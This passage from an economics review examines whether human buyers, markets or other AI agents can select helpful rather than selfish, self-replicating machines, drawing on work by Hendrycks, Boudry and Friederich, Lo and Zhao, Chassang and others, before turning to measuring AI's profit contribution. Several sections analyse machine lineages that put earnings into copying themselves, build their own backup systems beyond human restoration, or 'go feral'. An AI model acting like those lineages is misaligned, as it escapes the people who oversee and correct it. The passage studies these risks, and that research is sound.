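Records also help only if the price reflects them. In Ely and Szentes, buyers draw exactly the right conclusion from each signal in equilibrium. *Equilibrium Information Aggregation under Machine Learning* (Ellis, Piccione and Zhang, 2026) instead studies traders who use an algorithm to estimate an asset's value from the market price and their own private information. The algorithm simplifies the relations among many variables by letting each depend directly on at most one other.

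With perfectly rational traders, the price comes to reveal all private information as random variation in the asset's supply vanishes, but with the algorithm it never does. If the price revealed nearly everything, the algorithm would link each private signal to the price rather than to the value, and traders would ignore what they privately knew. Their demand would then not adjust to absorb changes in supply, so the market could not clear. Ellis and colleagues analyse a financial asset, so the result doesn't carry over directly to machines, but it suggests that better records need not improve prices to the same degree if buyers rely on software to read those records.

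### Copying that is less than exact

A one per cent advantage matters only if it lasts for hundreds of generations. It lasts that long in the model because copying is exact apart from rare errors.

Suppose instead that each generation inherits only half of its parent's deviation. A line that starts with *h* = 1.01 has *h* = 1.005 in the next generation and 1.0025 in the one after. Even if buyers never catch it, the line grows by about two per cent in total and then stops. Exact copying is a fair assumption for software that moves unchanged from one robot to the next, but it is much less certain when one AI system helps to train another. The new system may resemble the old one only in some ways, and developers usually test it against their own targets.

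But imperfect inheritance doesn't rule out selection. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents built on large language models answer arithmetic problems, and their results change their balances. The experiment removes bankrupt agents, and the survivors pass on their traits with some variation. One market rewards accuracy, and another rewards short answers, measured in tokens. The agents never learn which market they are in or that they can go bankrupt, and they get no feedback on their answers.

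The two markets nevertheless produced agents that behaved differently. A third version of the experiment removed agents at random, to show how far traits would drift merely because some changes arise more often than others. This comparison matters for any claim that markets selected a trait, because a population can become more self-promoting even when self-promotion brings no advantage. The experiment supports the general idea that market results can shape software that has no information about the market. It doesn't test the theorem, in which deviants gain half a per cent per generation, because bankruptcy is a much coarser form of selection.

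### Software that responds to the count

The other simplification is that *h* never changes. Ely and Szentes expect more complex software to have more ways of invading, and a simple example supports this. Suppose a plant's software can read the official count while it is still building, and stops when the count reaches 1,100. It builds 1,150 robots when the error is −50 and 1,050 when the error is +50. It therefore builds 1,100 on average, and the official count never exceeds the limit. Its line grows by ten per cent per generation and doubles in about seven generations, whereas the best fixed deviation grew by only half a per cent per generation under strict buyers.

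This also works when all errors are equally likely, so uniform noise can offer protection only if the software doesn't respond to its own measurements. A buyer would soon notice a plant whose count was 1,100 every time if they kept records instead of looking only at the latest count.

Fixed software also rules out some helpful responses. A system that reacts to prices might make fewer copies when copies are cheap. How this would affect the theorem depends on the system's goals.

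*The Selfish Machine* doubts that even ruthless market competition would favour selfish AI systems as long as people, rather than machines, choose which systems to reproduce. How well this guards against selfishness depends on how accurately people choose.

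## How accurately people must select machines for selection to work

In Ely and Szentes's economy, people select the machines, and self-promoting machines spread because some of those choices are mistaken. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich are more hopeful about human choice because they compare AI development to domestication. They argue that AI systems are closer to farm animals than to wild ones, since developers and buyers decide which systems to copy and can select for docility and obedience, as breeders do.

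Boudry and Friederich criticise an argument that Dan Hendrycks made in 2023. In their summary, Hendrycks starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks argues that AI systems in a competitive economy meet all three. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, because helping others improves a creature's own chances of surviving and reproducing only in special circumstances, such as when the others are relatives or return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that these circumstances would hold for AI systems far more capable than people, so he expects selfish systems to outcompete the others.

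Boudry and Friederich reply that the three conditions are only a minimum. Evolution in the wild works through small, undirected changes that pass from parent to offspring. AI developers make large changes on purpose and borrow ideas from competitors, which blurs the lines of descent that selection works on. Most importantly, developers have some idea of what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich do accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's argument, that very capable AI systems could become a grave danger if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

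Both sides therefore agree that it matters who does the selecting. But a breeder can watch a dog for a year before letting it have puppies, and she breeds for the trait she cares about, while a warehouse manager pays for picked orders. Competition for the manager's business favours docile machines only if unruly ones pick fewer orders or she can recognise them in some other way. The comparison with breeding doesn't establish how often she must identify them correctly for selection to work.

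### Helping people as a form of insurance

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, quantifies how accurately people must select machines. It groups machines into lineages that share software and infrastructure. In each generation (one cycle of training and deployment), a machine either helps people or puts everything it earns into making copies of itself. Helping reduces the number of copies it makes by a fraction *c*.

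With probability *p*, a problem such as a fault in the shared software affects the whole lineage at once. Each machine then leaves *h<sub>A</sub>* copies on its own and another *h<sub>H</sub>* if people restore it. People restore a helpful machine with probability *s* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they choose, and *s* = 0.5 is no better than chance.

Helping reduces the number of copies in every normal generation, but it can still survive, because growth compounds. A lineage that doubles twenty times and then loses every machine has no descendants. A lineage that keeps some helpful machines grows a little more slowly, but people restart part of it after the failure. Over many generations, the winner is the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth. If a share *f* of its machines helps, and a selfish machine normally leaves *m* copies,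 that average is

*p* log[(1 − *s*)*h<sub>H</sub>* + *h<sub>A</sub>* + *f*(2*s* − 1)*h<sub>H</sub>*] + (1 − *p*) log[*m*(1 − *fc*)].

Suppose a few machines in an entirely selfish lineage start to help. Each of them gives up a fraction *c* of its copies in normal generations. After a failure, it can expect (2*s* − 1)*h<sub>H</sub>* more copies than a selfish machine, which can expect (1 − *s*)*h<sub>H</sub>* + *h<sub>A</sub>*. Helping therefore spreads only if

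*p* · (2*s* − 1)*h<sub>H</sub>* / [(1 − *s*)*h<sub>H</sub>* + *h<sub>A</sub>*] > (1 − *p*)*c*.

Only the ratio of the two restoration capacities matters. Writing *k* for *h<sub>A</sub>*/*h<sub>H</sub>* and rearranging gives both of Lo and Zhao's thresholds. People must choose with an accuracy of more than

*s*<sub>min</sub> = [(1 − *p*)*c*(1 + *k*) + *p*] / [(1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*],

and the machines' ability to restore themselves, relative to what people can do for them, must stay below

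*k*<sub>max</sub> = (2*s* − 1)*p* / [(1 − *p*)*c*] − (1 − *s*).

If a failure occurs in one generation out of fifty (*p* = 0.02) and the cost of helping is 10 per cent (*c* = 0.10), people must be right more than 85.5 per cent of the time when machines can't restore themselves at all. With the same values, if people are never wrong, helping dies out once machines can restore themselves about 20 per cent as well as people can. The paper gives the 20 per cent figure, and the rest of the table follows from its formulas.

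| Accuracy of people's choices | Share of machines that helps, if none can restore itself | Self-restoration at which helping dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% of human capacity |
| 95% | 15% | 13% |
| 90% | 8% | 6% |
| 85% | 0% | none needed |

Even if people select machines perfectly, only one machine in five helps, because the share of helpful machines can't exceed *p*/*c* when restoration is the only reward. That share may be too small for the human population to survive. In the model, more than half of the machines must help if a selfish machine harms people as much as a helpful one benefits them and this influence keeps growing as machines multiply.

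An accuracy of 85.5 per cent is hard to reach using company accounts. Suppose that half of all machines are helpful, that a helpful one adds $2,000 a month to its firm's profit, and that chance makes monthly profit vary with a standard deviation of $10,000. Someone who sorted the machines by average profit would need more than nine years of accounts from each firm to reach that accuracy. One month of accounts would be enough if about 110 otherwise similar firms used the same software and the chance variations in their profits were independent.

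People must select far more accurately if all machines in a lineage do the same thing at the same time, as copies of one program might. The lineage can then no longer spread its risk by having a few machines help while the rest multiply. Lo and Zhao work out this case in an appendix. With the same values of *p* and *c*, their condition requires an accuracy of about 99.4 per cent, which would take more than fifty years of accounts instead of nine.

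### Paying for help, and paying to check

These thresholds apply when people do nothing for helpful machines except restore them after a failure. A market can also pay them in normal times. Lo and Zhao include a reward *B*, measured as a fraction of the copies a selfish machine normally makes, and show that every machine in the fastest-growing lineage helps if

(2*s* − 1)*B* ≥ *c*.

A large reward can therefore make up for poor judgement. With a cost of 10 per cent, people who are right 85.5 per cent of the time need to offer a reward of about 14 per cent. People who are right 60 per cent of the time need to offer 50 per cent, and two out of five selfish machines would also receive it. This is more encouraging for market oversight than the restoration thresholds, because a price premium is such a reward. But the premium only works if it goes to machines that help people, not just to those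 that make money for their owners.

The reward also matters when Lo and Zhao vary all the assumptions together. They drew 400,000 combinations of values from illustrative ranges, with machines that could not restore themselves. Enough machines helped to meet their condition for human survival in 2.4 per cent of draws without a reward and in 36.4 per cent with a 20 per cent reward. They warn against reading these figures as probabilities, because nobody has good estimates of the inputs.

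Machines can come to depend less on people even if people's judgement stays the same. A lineage can spend some of its earnings on its own backup systems, and once these provide more protection per unit of earnings than helping people does, selection completely replaces the help with backups. Growth in the number of machines can have the same effect if people have a fixed capacity to restore them. In the example with perfect choices, suppose machines can restore themselves 10 per cent as well as people can, so about 10 per cent of them help people. If the number of machines doubles, people can do half as much for each one, and the share that helps falls to 0.4 per cent.

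People may also stop checking which machines were helpful. Checking takes effort, but it is a public good because everyone benefits if machines become more helpful, including those who never checked. In the model, checking slows the population growth of the people who do it. If they get no more of the benefit than anyone else, their share of the population shrinks to zero, and the helpfulness of machines disappears too.

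A private benefit from checking may not be enough to prevent this. If the people who check never make mistakes and everyone else chooses at random, 71 per cent of people have to check to reach an average accuracy of 85.5 per cent. If fewer people check, no machines help, so the checkers get no benefit until checking is already common.

Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited human trait, so it would disappear over generations, but buyers could stop checking when they next renew a lease. However, a manager who tests a picking system before renting it keeps most of the gain from choosing the better one. She therefore has a strong incentive to check anything that affects her own profit, but little incentive to check for night-time noise or a risk she shares with the whole economy.

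### When the machines do the selecting

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) removes people from the selection process and asks whether AI agents could keep one another aligned. In his simulation, a large language model manages 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. Each farm has its own short list of principles, which Chassang calls a constitution. This list is the agent's only memory.

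In each round, an agent picks a seed and meets a partner that grows the other crop. Each sees the other's principles before deciding whether to trade. If both agree, they turn their crops into beer, and each decides how much beer to give to people and how much to invest in expansion. Forty farms then close and new ones replace them. The more an agent invests, the more likely it is to win a new farm, which inherits the agent's principles. The agents revise their principles after every round. For each farm, there is also a one in four chance that the model rewrites one principle from scratch, using only what happened in the latest round.

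Chassang compared four sets of starting principles, with ten runs of 100 rounds each. All four included an instruction for agents to give people at least half of the beer, although the pragmatic version allowed 30 per cent when the partner had not committed to sharing.

| Starting rule on trade | Beer for people | Share of all beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade with anyone | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
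| Trade only with agents that share | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Also require partners to have a rule like this one | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
| Pragmatic: relax the rules when sharing is low | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

Simple altruism disappeared quickly because it did not penalize selfishness. An agent that keeps all its beer can invest twice as much as one that gives half away. If harvests are equal, a lone selfish agent among altruists would multiply by about 1.4 per round.

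Refusing to trade with selfish agents slows them down, but an agent can keep sharing and drop the refusal rule. It loses nothing, because no other agent checks for that rule. Once enough agents have dropped it, selfishness becomes advantageous again. A further rule against trading with agents that dropped the first one has the same weakness, because agents can drop that rule too. Chassang proves that no finite stack of such rules is stable.

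A recursive rule closes the gap by requiring partners to follow the same rule, including this requirement. In the mathematical version, a population that follows it can drive out any small group of deviants, because the deviants can trade only among themselves. A larger group can survive. Suppose a fraction *u* of the population is selfish and the rest follow the rule and give away half. Selfish agents find a willing partner with probability *u* and invest everything, while rule-followers find one with probability 1 − *u* and invest half. The two groups grow equally fast when *u* = (1 − *u*)/2, or *u* = 1/3, and above that fraction the selfish agents grow faster.

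Once more than a third of the population is selfish, the enforcers' strictness puts them at a disadvantage, because they refuse more and more trades while still giving away half their beer. Enforcers would have to reach two thirds of a selfish population to take it over. Repeated mutations therefore push the population towards selfishness in the long run. Chassang's formula implies that even in a population of ten, enforcers would dominate only about one five-hundredth of the time when mutations are rare. Similarly, in the simulations, recursive enforcement preserved sharing for longer than the simpler rule but then collapsed more steeply. It also brought people hardly any more beer, because so many trades failed.

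Pragmatic agents avoid the trap by being strict only when they are a clear majority. In the theoretical version, they trade with anyone and share nothing while they are a minority. If they will later give away half, they must not start sharing until they make up at least two thirds of the population. If they face a single selfish type and mutations are very rare, the population then spends at least half of its time, in the long run, in the state where everyone is pragmatic and shares.

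The simulated version was milder, applying the full trading rules only when agents had given people more than 40 per cent of all beer in the previous round. People received about a quarter more beer than under either kind of strict enforcement, but sharing still declined over time. Chassang got broadly similar results with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. All his runs tied expansion to investment, so they don't separate the effect of selection on the decline from that of the repeated rewriting, which also had to fit useful facts about seeds into a limited list.

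All the enforcement rules depend on agents seeing each other's principles. Chassang names this as his main strong assumption. He notes that Anthropic publishes details of the constitution for its Claude models, but that it is harder to verify that a model applies the constitution to every important decision.

Economic signals are a poor substitute. Sales and investment figures could show whether an agent shares its beer, but not whether it would refuse to trade with a selfish partner. As long as everyone shares, agents with and without that rule accept the same trades and produce the same results. Their behavior differs only when selfish agents are already there. One part of the pragmatic rule is easier to supply, because the average share of beer that goes to people is an ordinary economic statistic.

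### Choosing among developers with different biases

A customer might need less information if developers have to compete for her. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study a user who can choose among several AI systems, none of which is perfectly aligned with her goals. Each developer commits to how its system will behave. The user evaluates all the systems and uses only the one that would serve her best.

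The condition is that some weighted average of the developers' goals is close to the user's own goal. In one example, a doctor chooses among AI advisers, each backed by a drug company. Every adviser cares about the patient's health but also gains when the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. If each drug has one maker and all the makers take part, the average gain from these biases is the same whatever she prescribes, so the average of the advisers' goals ranks treatments exactly as the doctor does.

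Let *ε* be the largest gap between the user's utility and the weighted average of the developers' utilities, after adding a constant if necessary. In any equilibrium, the user does at most 2*ε* worse than she would with a perfectly aligned system. Suppose she did worse than that. Any developer could then win her over by offering the perfectly aligned system. In equilibrium none of them wants to, so each must get at least as much utility from the current outcome as from the ideal one. The same is then true of the weighted average. Since that average is within *ε* of the user's own utility for both outcomes, she can't be more than 2*ε* worse off.

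The user must predict how well each system would serve her, but she doesn't need to know the developers' goals or the weights. Collina and colleagues assume that she predicts without error, though their argument still holds if her errors are small. If she misjudges each system by at most *η*, she still prefers a perfectly aligned system whenever it beats her current choice by more than 2*η*. Her loss is then at most 2*ε* or 2*η*, whichever is larger.

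A small error therefore causes only a small loss here, whereas in Ely and Szentes's model it can eventually leave people with nothing to consume. The results differ because the developers in this game choose only once, and a slightly bad system doesn't leave more copies than a good one. The loss may no longer be small if developers learn to exploit her test and her mistakes grow.

The condition on the developers' goals is harder to rely on. Biases towards different brands can cancel out, but a bias that all developers share remains in every weighted average of their goals. For example, developers might all gain when customers buy more machines than they need. Self-promotion is also a shared bias, at least when it increases the total number of machines rather than just replacing one developer's machines with another's.

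Collina and colleagues tested whether averages come closer to a user's goals. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then repeated this with 100 reworded versions of its instructions. The best weighted combination had about half the error of the best single version. For average human film ratings, the error fell by more than 70 per cent, although an unweighted average did worse than the best single version. Combinations of nine language models also came closer to individual people's answers in opinion surveys than any single model did.

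These results support the condition for tastes and opinions. They provide little evidence about the commercial interests of real developers, because rewording a prompt doesn't give anyone a reason to sell more machines. The researchers also calculated equilibria for small artificial markets with up to six developers. In most cases, adding a second developer already helped the user considerably.

### What the selector has to know

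The models ask for different kinds of information, and only some of it resembles what a firm's results can provide.

| Who selects | What the selector must know | How accurate it must be |
|---|---|---|
| People who restore machines after a failure | Which machines helped people | Above 85.5% in the example, or 99.4% if a lineage acts as one |
| People who also reward machines in normal times | The same | Barely better than chance, if the reward is large enough |
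| Agents that choose trading partners | The partner's principles, including its rules about other agents | Exact in the theory |
| A customer who chooses one developer | How well each system would serve her | An error of *η* costs at most 2*η*, if the developers' biases cancel out |

A deploying firm's profit is the signal closest to what the firm needs to know as a customer, because it measures how well a machine serves the firm. It is weaker evidence of whether the machine helped anyone else, and it doesn't show what principles the machine has. The case for using the market to select docile machines is therefore strongest where an unruly machine harms its buyer, though even then the buyer has to work out how much of the profit to attribute to the machine.

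## Working out a machine's contribution from company accounts

A firm's profit is a weak measure of any one machine's contribution. Profit also depends on staff, buildings and customers, well-run firms often adopt new machines first, and a good machine can lower profit for a year before raising it. Even without these distortions, profits vary so much between firms that detecting a difference a buyer would care about takes data from hundreds of firms.

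### Where the machine enters the accounts

A simple production function for the warehouses, written in logarithms so that the parts add up, is

log *R* = log *P* + log *A* + *θm* + *α* log *K* + (1 − *α*) log *L*.

*R* is revenue, *P* is the price customers pay, *K* is the building and other equipment, and *L* is hours of work. *A* is how well the managers run the warehouse. *m* is 1 if the warehouse uses the new machine and 0 if it doesn't, so the machine's contribution is *θ*. If *θ* is 0.02, the same building and staff handle about 2 per cent more orders with the machine than without it.

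Suppose someone compares warehouses that have the machine with others of the same size and staffing. The average gap in log revenue is

*θ* + (gap in log *A*) + (gap in log *P*),

and the accounts contain only the sum. If the machine adds 2 per cent but its users were already 10 per cent more productive, it appears to add about 12 per cent. A machine that cuts output by 3 per cent would still appear to add 7. Collecting more accounts doesn't help, because a million warehouses would give the same wrong answer more precisely.

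Demand shocks enter through the gap in *P*, and they change profit by a larger percentage than revenue. Suppose the first warehouse takes in $200,000 a month and keeps $30,000 as profit. A machine that adds 2 per cent to revenue at no extra cost adds $4,000 to profit. If a rival's warehouse burns down and storage prices in the town rise by 5 per cent, profit rises by $10,000 for reasons unrelated to the machine.

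The formula also assumes that the machine adds the same percentage everywhere, which is unlikely when people and machines depend on each other. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate how easily AI output can stand in for human effort in software development. Their elasticity of substitution is 0.25, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all. With equal weights on AI output *X* and human effort *H* (the weights are only for illustration), this gives

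*Y* = (½*X*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

Doubling either AI output (*X*) or human effort (*H*) alone raises final output by 21 per cent, while doubling both raises it by 100 per cent. More than half of that gain therefore appears only when both increase, and no accounting rule can divide that part between the machine and the staff. If human effort stayed the same, even unlimited AI output would raise final output by only 26 per cent. A machine that looks mediocre in one firm may be excellent in another that has more people to finish the work.

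### Better firms adopt first

There is good evidence that businesses that use AI differ from those that don't. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) found in *Firm Data on AI* that 69 per cent of the firms they surveyed use AI, and that younger and more productive firms are more likely to use it. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 factories in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*. They found that 22.8 per cent reported any use of AI in 2021, and that use was more common in larger plants and those with more structured production management.

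A companion paper, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), finds that the apparent benefit of AI disappears when more similar plants are compared. Before any adjustment, plants that use more AI produce more value. Once the researchers account for size, industry and a few other characteristics, the link is too weak to distinguish from zero. When they also account for buildings and equipment, the link turns negative, and plants with AI use one standard deviation above the average are 1.33 per cent less productive.

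Among otherwise similar plants, those with higher productivity in 2019 were no more likely to use AI in 2021, so past success alone doesn't explain the pattern. The bias seems to come from things that tend to accompany AI, such as scale and capital. This is somewhat encouraging because a careful analyst can measure both, but a buyer who sees only her rival's profit figure can't correct for them.

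### Profit that falls before it rises

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* why a useful new technology can look unproductive at first. Firms have to train workers, redesign processes and write software around it. This takes time and money that could have gone into ordinary output, and the know-how it creates doesn't appear on the balance sheet. Measured productivity therefore understates what the firm is producing at first and overstates it later, when the know-how starts to raise ordinary output. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises in a J shape.

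Their model adds investment *I* to the production function, so output is worth *pF*(*K*, *N*, *I*, *A*), where *N* stands for labour and other variable inputs. Installing equipment disrupts production, so an extra unit of investment changes output by *F<sub>I</sub>*, which is negative. If the equipment's price is *z*, its full cost is *z* − *pF<sub>I</sub>*. For example, a $100,000 robot whose installation causes $30,000 of lost output costs $130,000 in total.

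The published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) estimates that the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official measure, after adjusting for hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software. This is a national estimate, so it is a poor guide to how far off any one firm's accounts are.

A good machine and a bad one can produce the same annual result, so a buyer may not be able to tell them apart from a company's annual accounts. Suppose a new picking system costs a warehouse $10,000 a month for six months while staff learn to use it, and then adds $6,000 a month to profit. It loses $24,000 in the first year and pays for itself only after 16 months. A system that loses $2,000 every month also ends the year $24,000 down. Monthly figures would show the first system making money from the seventh month, but an annual report would not.

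McElheran and colleagues find such an early dip in American factories, and they attribute it to both real disruption and measurement. AI use increased stocks of half-finished goods and investment in robots, and reduced the number of workers. At older plants, about half of the productivity loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well.

The size of the dip depends heavily on the method. To account for hidden differences between plants, McElheran and colleagues used plant managers' answers about what was limiting AI use. Plants whose managers did not name a lack of AI expertise used more AI. The researchers argue that the reasons for this had little to do with how well the plants ran. On this estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use cut productivity by about 44 per cent and profit by about $11 million, roughly the average plant's entire profit. But the estimate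 applies only to plants whose AI use depended on having that expertise. These made up about 3 per cent of the sample and were less digitised than most. When the researchers instead followed the same businesses from 2012 to 2017, the loss was about 2 per cent.

Manufacturers that used AI by 2017 had faster growth in employment, sales and labour productivity up to 2021. The figures cover only firms still operating in 2021, so some of the improvement may come from failed firms dropping out of the data. The surveys also predate large language models and mostly concern uses such as quality inspection and maintenance forecasts.

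Part of the benefit may even appear in another plant's accounts. McElheran and colleagues estimate that, in firms that used AI somewhere, plants without AI had 40 per cent higher labour productivity. If the machine helped raise productivity at a plant that didn't use it, someone who compared the two plants would count that gain against the machine.

### How many firms it takes

Now suppose that none of these biases exist. Two machines are in use at otherwise similar firms, and their users' profit margins differ only because of the machines and luck. The number of firms needed in each group is about

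*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² *σ*²/*d*²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of profit margins and *d* is the true difference between the groups. The 1.96 limits false alarms to one in twenty when the machines are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance, known as the test's power, of detecting a difference that really exists. If margins have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the formula gives these numbers.

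| True difference in profit margin | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 63 |
| 2 points | 390 |
| 1 point | 1,600 |
| half a point | 6,300 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of firms needed. For a warehouse with monthly revenue of $200,000, two points of margin are worth $4,000 a month, a tenth of its rent for the machine. A buyer would want to know about an advantage of that size, but few systems have the 390 comparable users with published margins needed to detect it.

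Using too few firms leaves the buyer uncertain and can also lead them to overpay. Suppose the true difference is half a point and a study compares two groups of 390 firms. The measured difference must reach about 1.4 points to be statistically significant, which happens in about one study in nine. Every study that finds a significant difference therefore reports one at least 2.8 times too large. A buyer who waited for a significant result and then paid what it seemed to justify would offer at least $2,800 a month extra for an advantage worth $1,000.

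Alchian's warning about luck applies here too. If ten machines are equally good and each has 390 users, the one with the highest average margin will typically look about 0.8 points better than the rest of the market.

### What happened when advertisers tried to measure profit

Companies have spent large sums on advertising for decades, and its effect on profit is also hard to see. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online experiments with large American retailers and financial firms, which had spent $2.8 million on the campaigns. The experiments randomised who saw the adverts and linked the adverts to individual purchases, so the data were much better than company accounts.

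In Lewis and Rao's representative campaign, the adverts cost 14 cents per person. Sales over the period averaged $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75. With a gross margin of 50 per cent, the campaign had to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25 per cent return. An experiment with 200,000 people would miss this effect 74 per cent of the time. An experiment with two million people would detect it about 95 per cent of the time, but would only distinguish a profitable campaign from one that had no effect. Distinguishing a 15 per cent return from a 5 per cent loss typically takes hundreds of millions of person-weeks. The published version of their paper, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), reports that the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide.

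Adoption bias also affects advertising, because advertisers aim adverts at likely customers. If showing an advert to one person costs half a cent and each extra sale brings $30 in profit, the advert pays for itself when it persuades one person in 6,000 to buy. If the people who see it were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than everyone else, that difference is 600 times as large as the effect the advert needs to break even.

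Lewis and Rao conclude that there is little "selective pressure" on how much firms advertise. They found that similar firms in the same industry spent vastly different amounts, as one would expect if firms rarely suffered for choosing wrong. Selective pressure on machines could also be weak if no firm's profit clearly showed which machine was better.

Machines should be easier to judge than adverts in one respect, because a difference of two margin points is a fifth of a standard deviation, while the advert's effect was about one two-hundredth of one. But there may be only a few dozen warehouses with the same picking system, while an online retailer can observe millions of customers.

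### More code, but little visible profit

Software companies are a good place to study the effect of AI, because they adopted it early and record most of what their staff do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a batch of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check, and merging adds it to the product.

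The average rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. It is less clear how much of this increase came from AI, because the company did not assign the tools at random and early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before they started using them. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer with his or her own past and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate was 1.46 times as many pull requests at the level of AI use in April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains after adoption of about 14 and 18 per cent, but neither was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

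The count of pull requests leaves out the extra spending and review work. Monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Reverts and quick fixes did not become a larger share of the work, so there was no obvious collapse in quality, but these measures miss many defects. The study has no profit data. Whether 23 extra pull requests a month were worth the $856 and the reviewers' time depends on what those changes did for customers.

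Demirer and colleagues measured output closer to the customer. They matched more than 100,000 users of GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. Together, three generations of AI tools raised the number of commits, which are saved sets of code changes, by 180 per cent. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50 per cent, and releases rose by only 30 per cent. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the most autonomous tools cannot release software themselves, so the figure for releases doesn't include a direct effect from them.

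Across four app marketplaces, more new apps appeared overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. So a buyer who judged a coding tool by commits would value it much more than one who judged it by releases, and one who judged it only by app use might not buy it. App use is closest to what customers pay for, but it leaves out software that companies write for themselves, and new apps may need time to find users.

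Surveys of whole firms find even less. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) describe the same survey as Barrero and colleagues, which covered nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. If productivity varied between firms as much as margins do in the example above, detecting a gain that small would require about 800 firms in each group. Executives who report no effect may therefore be right, or they may have no way to detect one.

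Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and also found a gap between AI's apparent productivity gains and the results firms could measure. They think this is probably because revenue arrives later, as the J-curve would suggest. They found that most firms use AI shallowly, mainly through subscriptions, and have invested little in new equipment. That makes a deep dip in profit less likely, but a large later gain less certain.

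Some benefits may never reach the accounts as revenue. *AI Dark Output*, a commentary by SemiAnalysis, an analyst firm that sells a tracker of such effects, gives the example of a company that replaces a $10,000 service performed by people with $10 of AI use. National output falls by $9,990, although the company gets the same work done. The company's own accounts show the benefit as a $9,990 fall in costs, but they are less informative about work that nobody would have paid a person to do. For example, a literature review that used to cost $2,000 and now costs $2 might improve a decision, but the accounts would record only the $2.

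### Machines change faster than accounts

Companies usually publish accounts every year or quarter. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that a model spends a median of about seven weeks at the top of its capability index. Firms don't switch every time a new model takes the lead, but many AI products update without the customer choosing a new version. The robots in a warehouse may stay the same for years while the software that directs them changes several times.

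When firms replace software partway through the year, the samples needed are much larger than those above. Suppose one version of the software raises its users' margins by two percentage points, but they replace it after seven weeks. Over the whole year, it adds only 0.27 points to their margins. Detecting that in annual accounts would take about 22,000 firms in each group instead of 390, even if everything else in the year were the same for both groups.

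He and colleagues had monthly data on individual developers and still could not separate the effects of the models. Three major models came out during their study, in September 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. The researchers looked for a jump in pull requests after each release. As a check, they ran the same test on August 2025, when there had been no release, and found as large an effect. AI use across the company was rising so steeply that almost any date would have looked like a turning point.

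The gains also built up more slowly than the models changed. Developers produced about 1.5 times as many pull requests three months after they started using AI, and twice as many after nine months. By then, many had probably used several models, and some of the improvement came from their own experience. A buyer can reasonably conclude that AI coding tools were useful to that company, but she can't tell from this which model to rent now.

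In practice, prices may reflect a product's name rather than the particular machine. If last year's version was good, its reputation will raise the rent of this year's version, even if the developer has made the software worse. The name is a useful signal only to the extent that successive versions are similar.

### Trying a machine in half the warehouses

A firm with many sites can estimate a machine's contribution better than an outsider who has only the firm's accounts. Suppose a company owns 40 warehouses and randomly chooses 20 to get a new picking system first. Well-run warehouses are then no more likely to get it than the others, which removes the adoption bias. A nationwide rise in storage prices affects both groups, so it cancels out when the company compares them. The company can also compare each warehouse with its own past, which removes the effect of permanent differences such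 as a good location.

Comparing changes in margins also reduces the noise. If the correlation between a warehouse's margins in successive years is 0.8, detecting a two-point difference takes about 160 warehouses in each group instead of 390. With 20 in each, the company could reliably detect only differences of about 5.6 points or more, which is enough to catch a disastrous system but not a moderately wasteful one.

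The company can get a clearer answer by measuring something less noisy than profit, such as orders picked per hour. If the change in that rate has a standard deviation of 5 per cent, 16 warehouses in each group would be enough to detect a system that raises it by 5 per cent. But this would not show the system's effect on profit, and the software studies suggest that much of a gain in output can fail to reach profit.

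Software companies have already run such trials on individual staff. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three trials, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company, that gave randomly selected developers an AI coding assistant. Across 4,867 developers, the assistant increased completed tasks by 26 per cent. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 46 per cent. Even a randomised trial with thousands of people can therefore leave a buyer unsure whether a tool helps a little or a lot.

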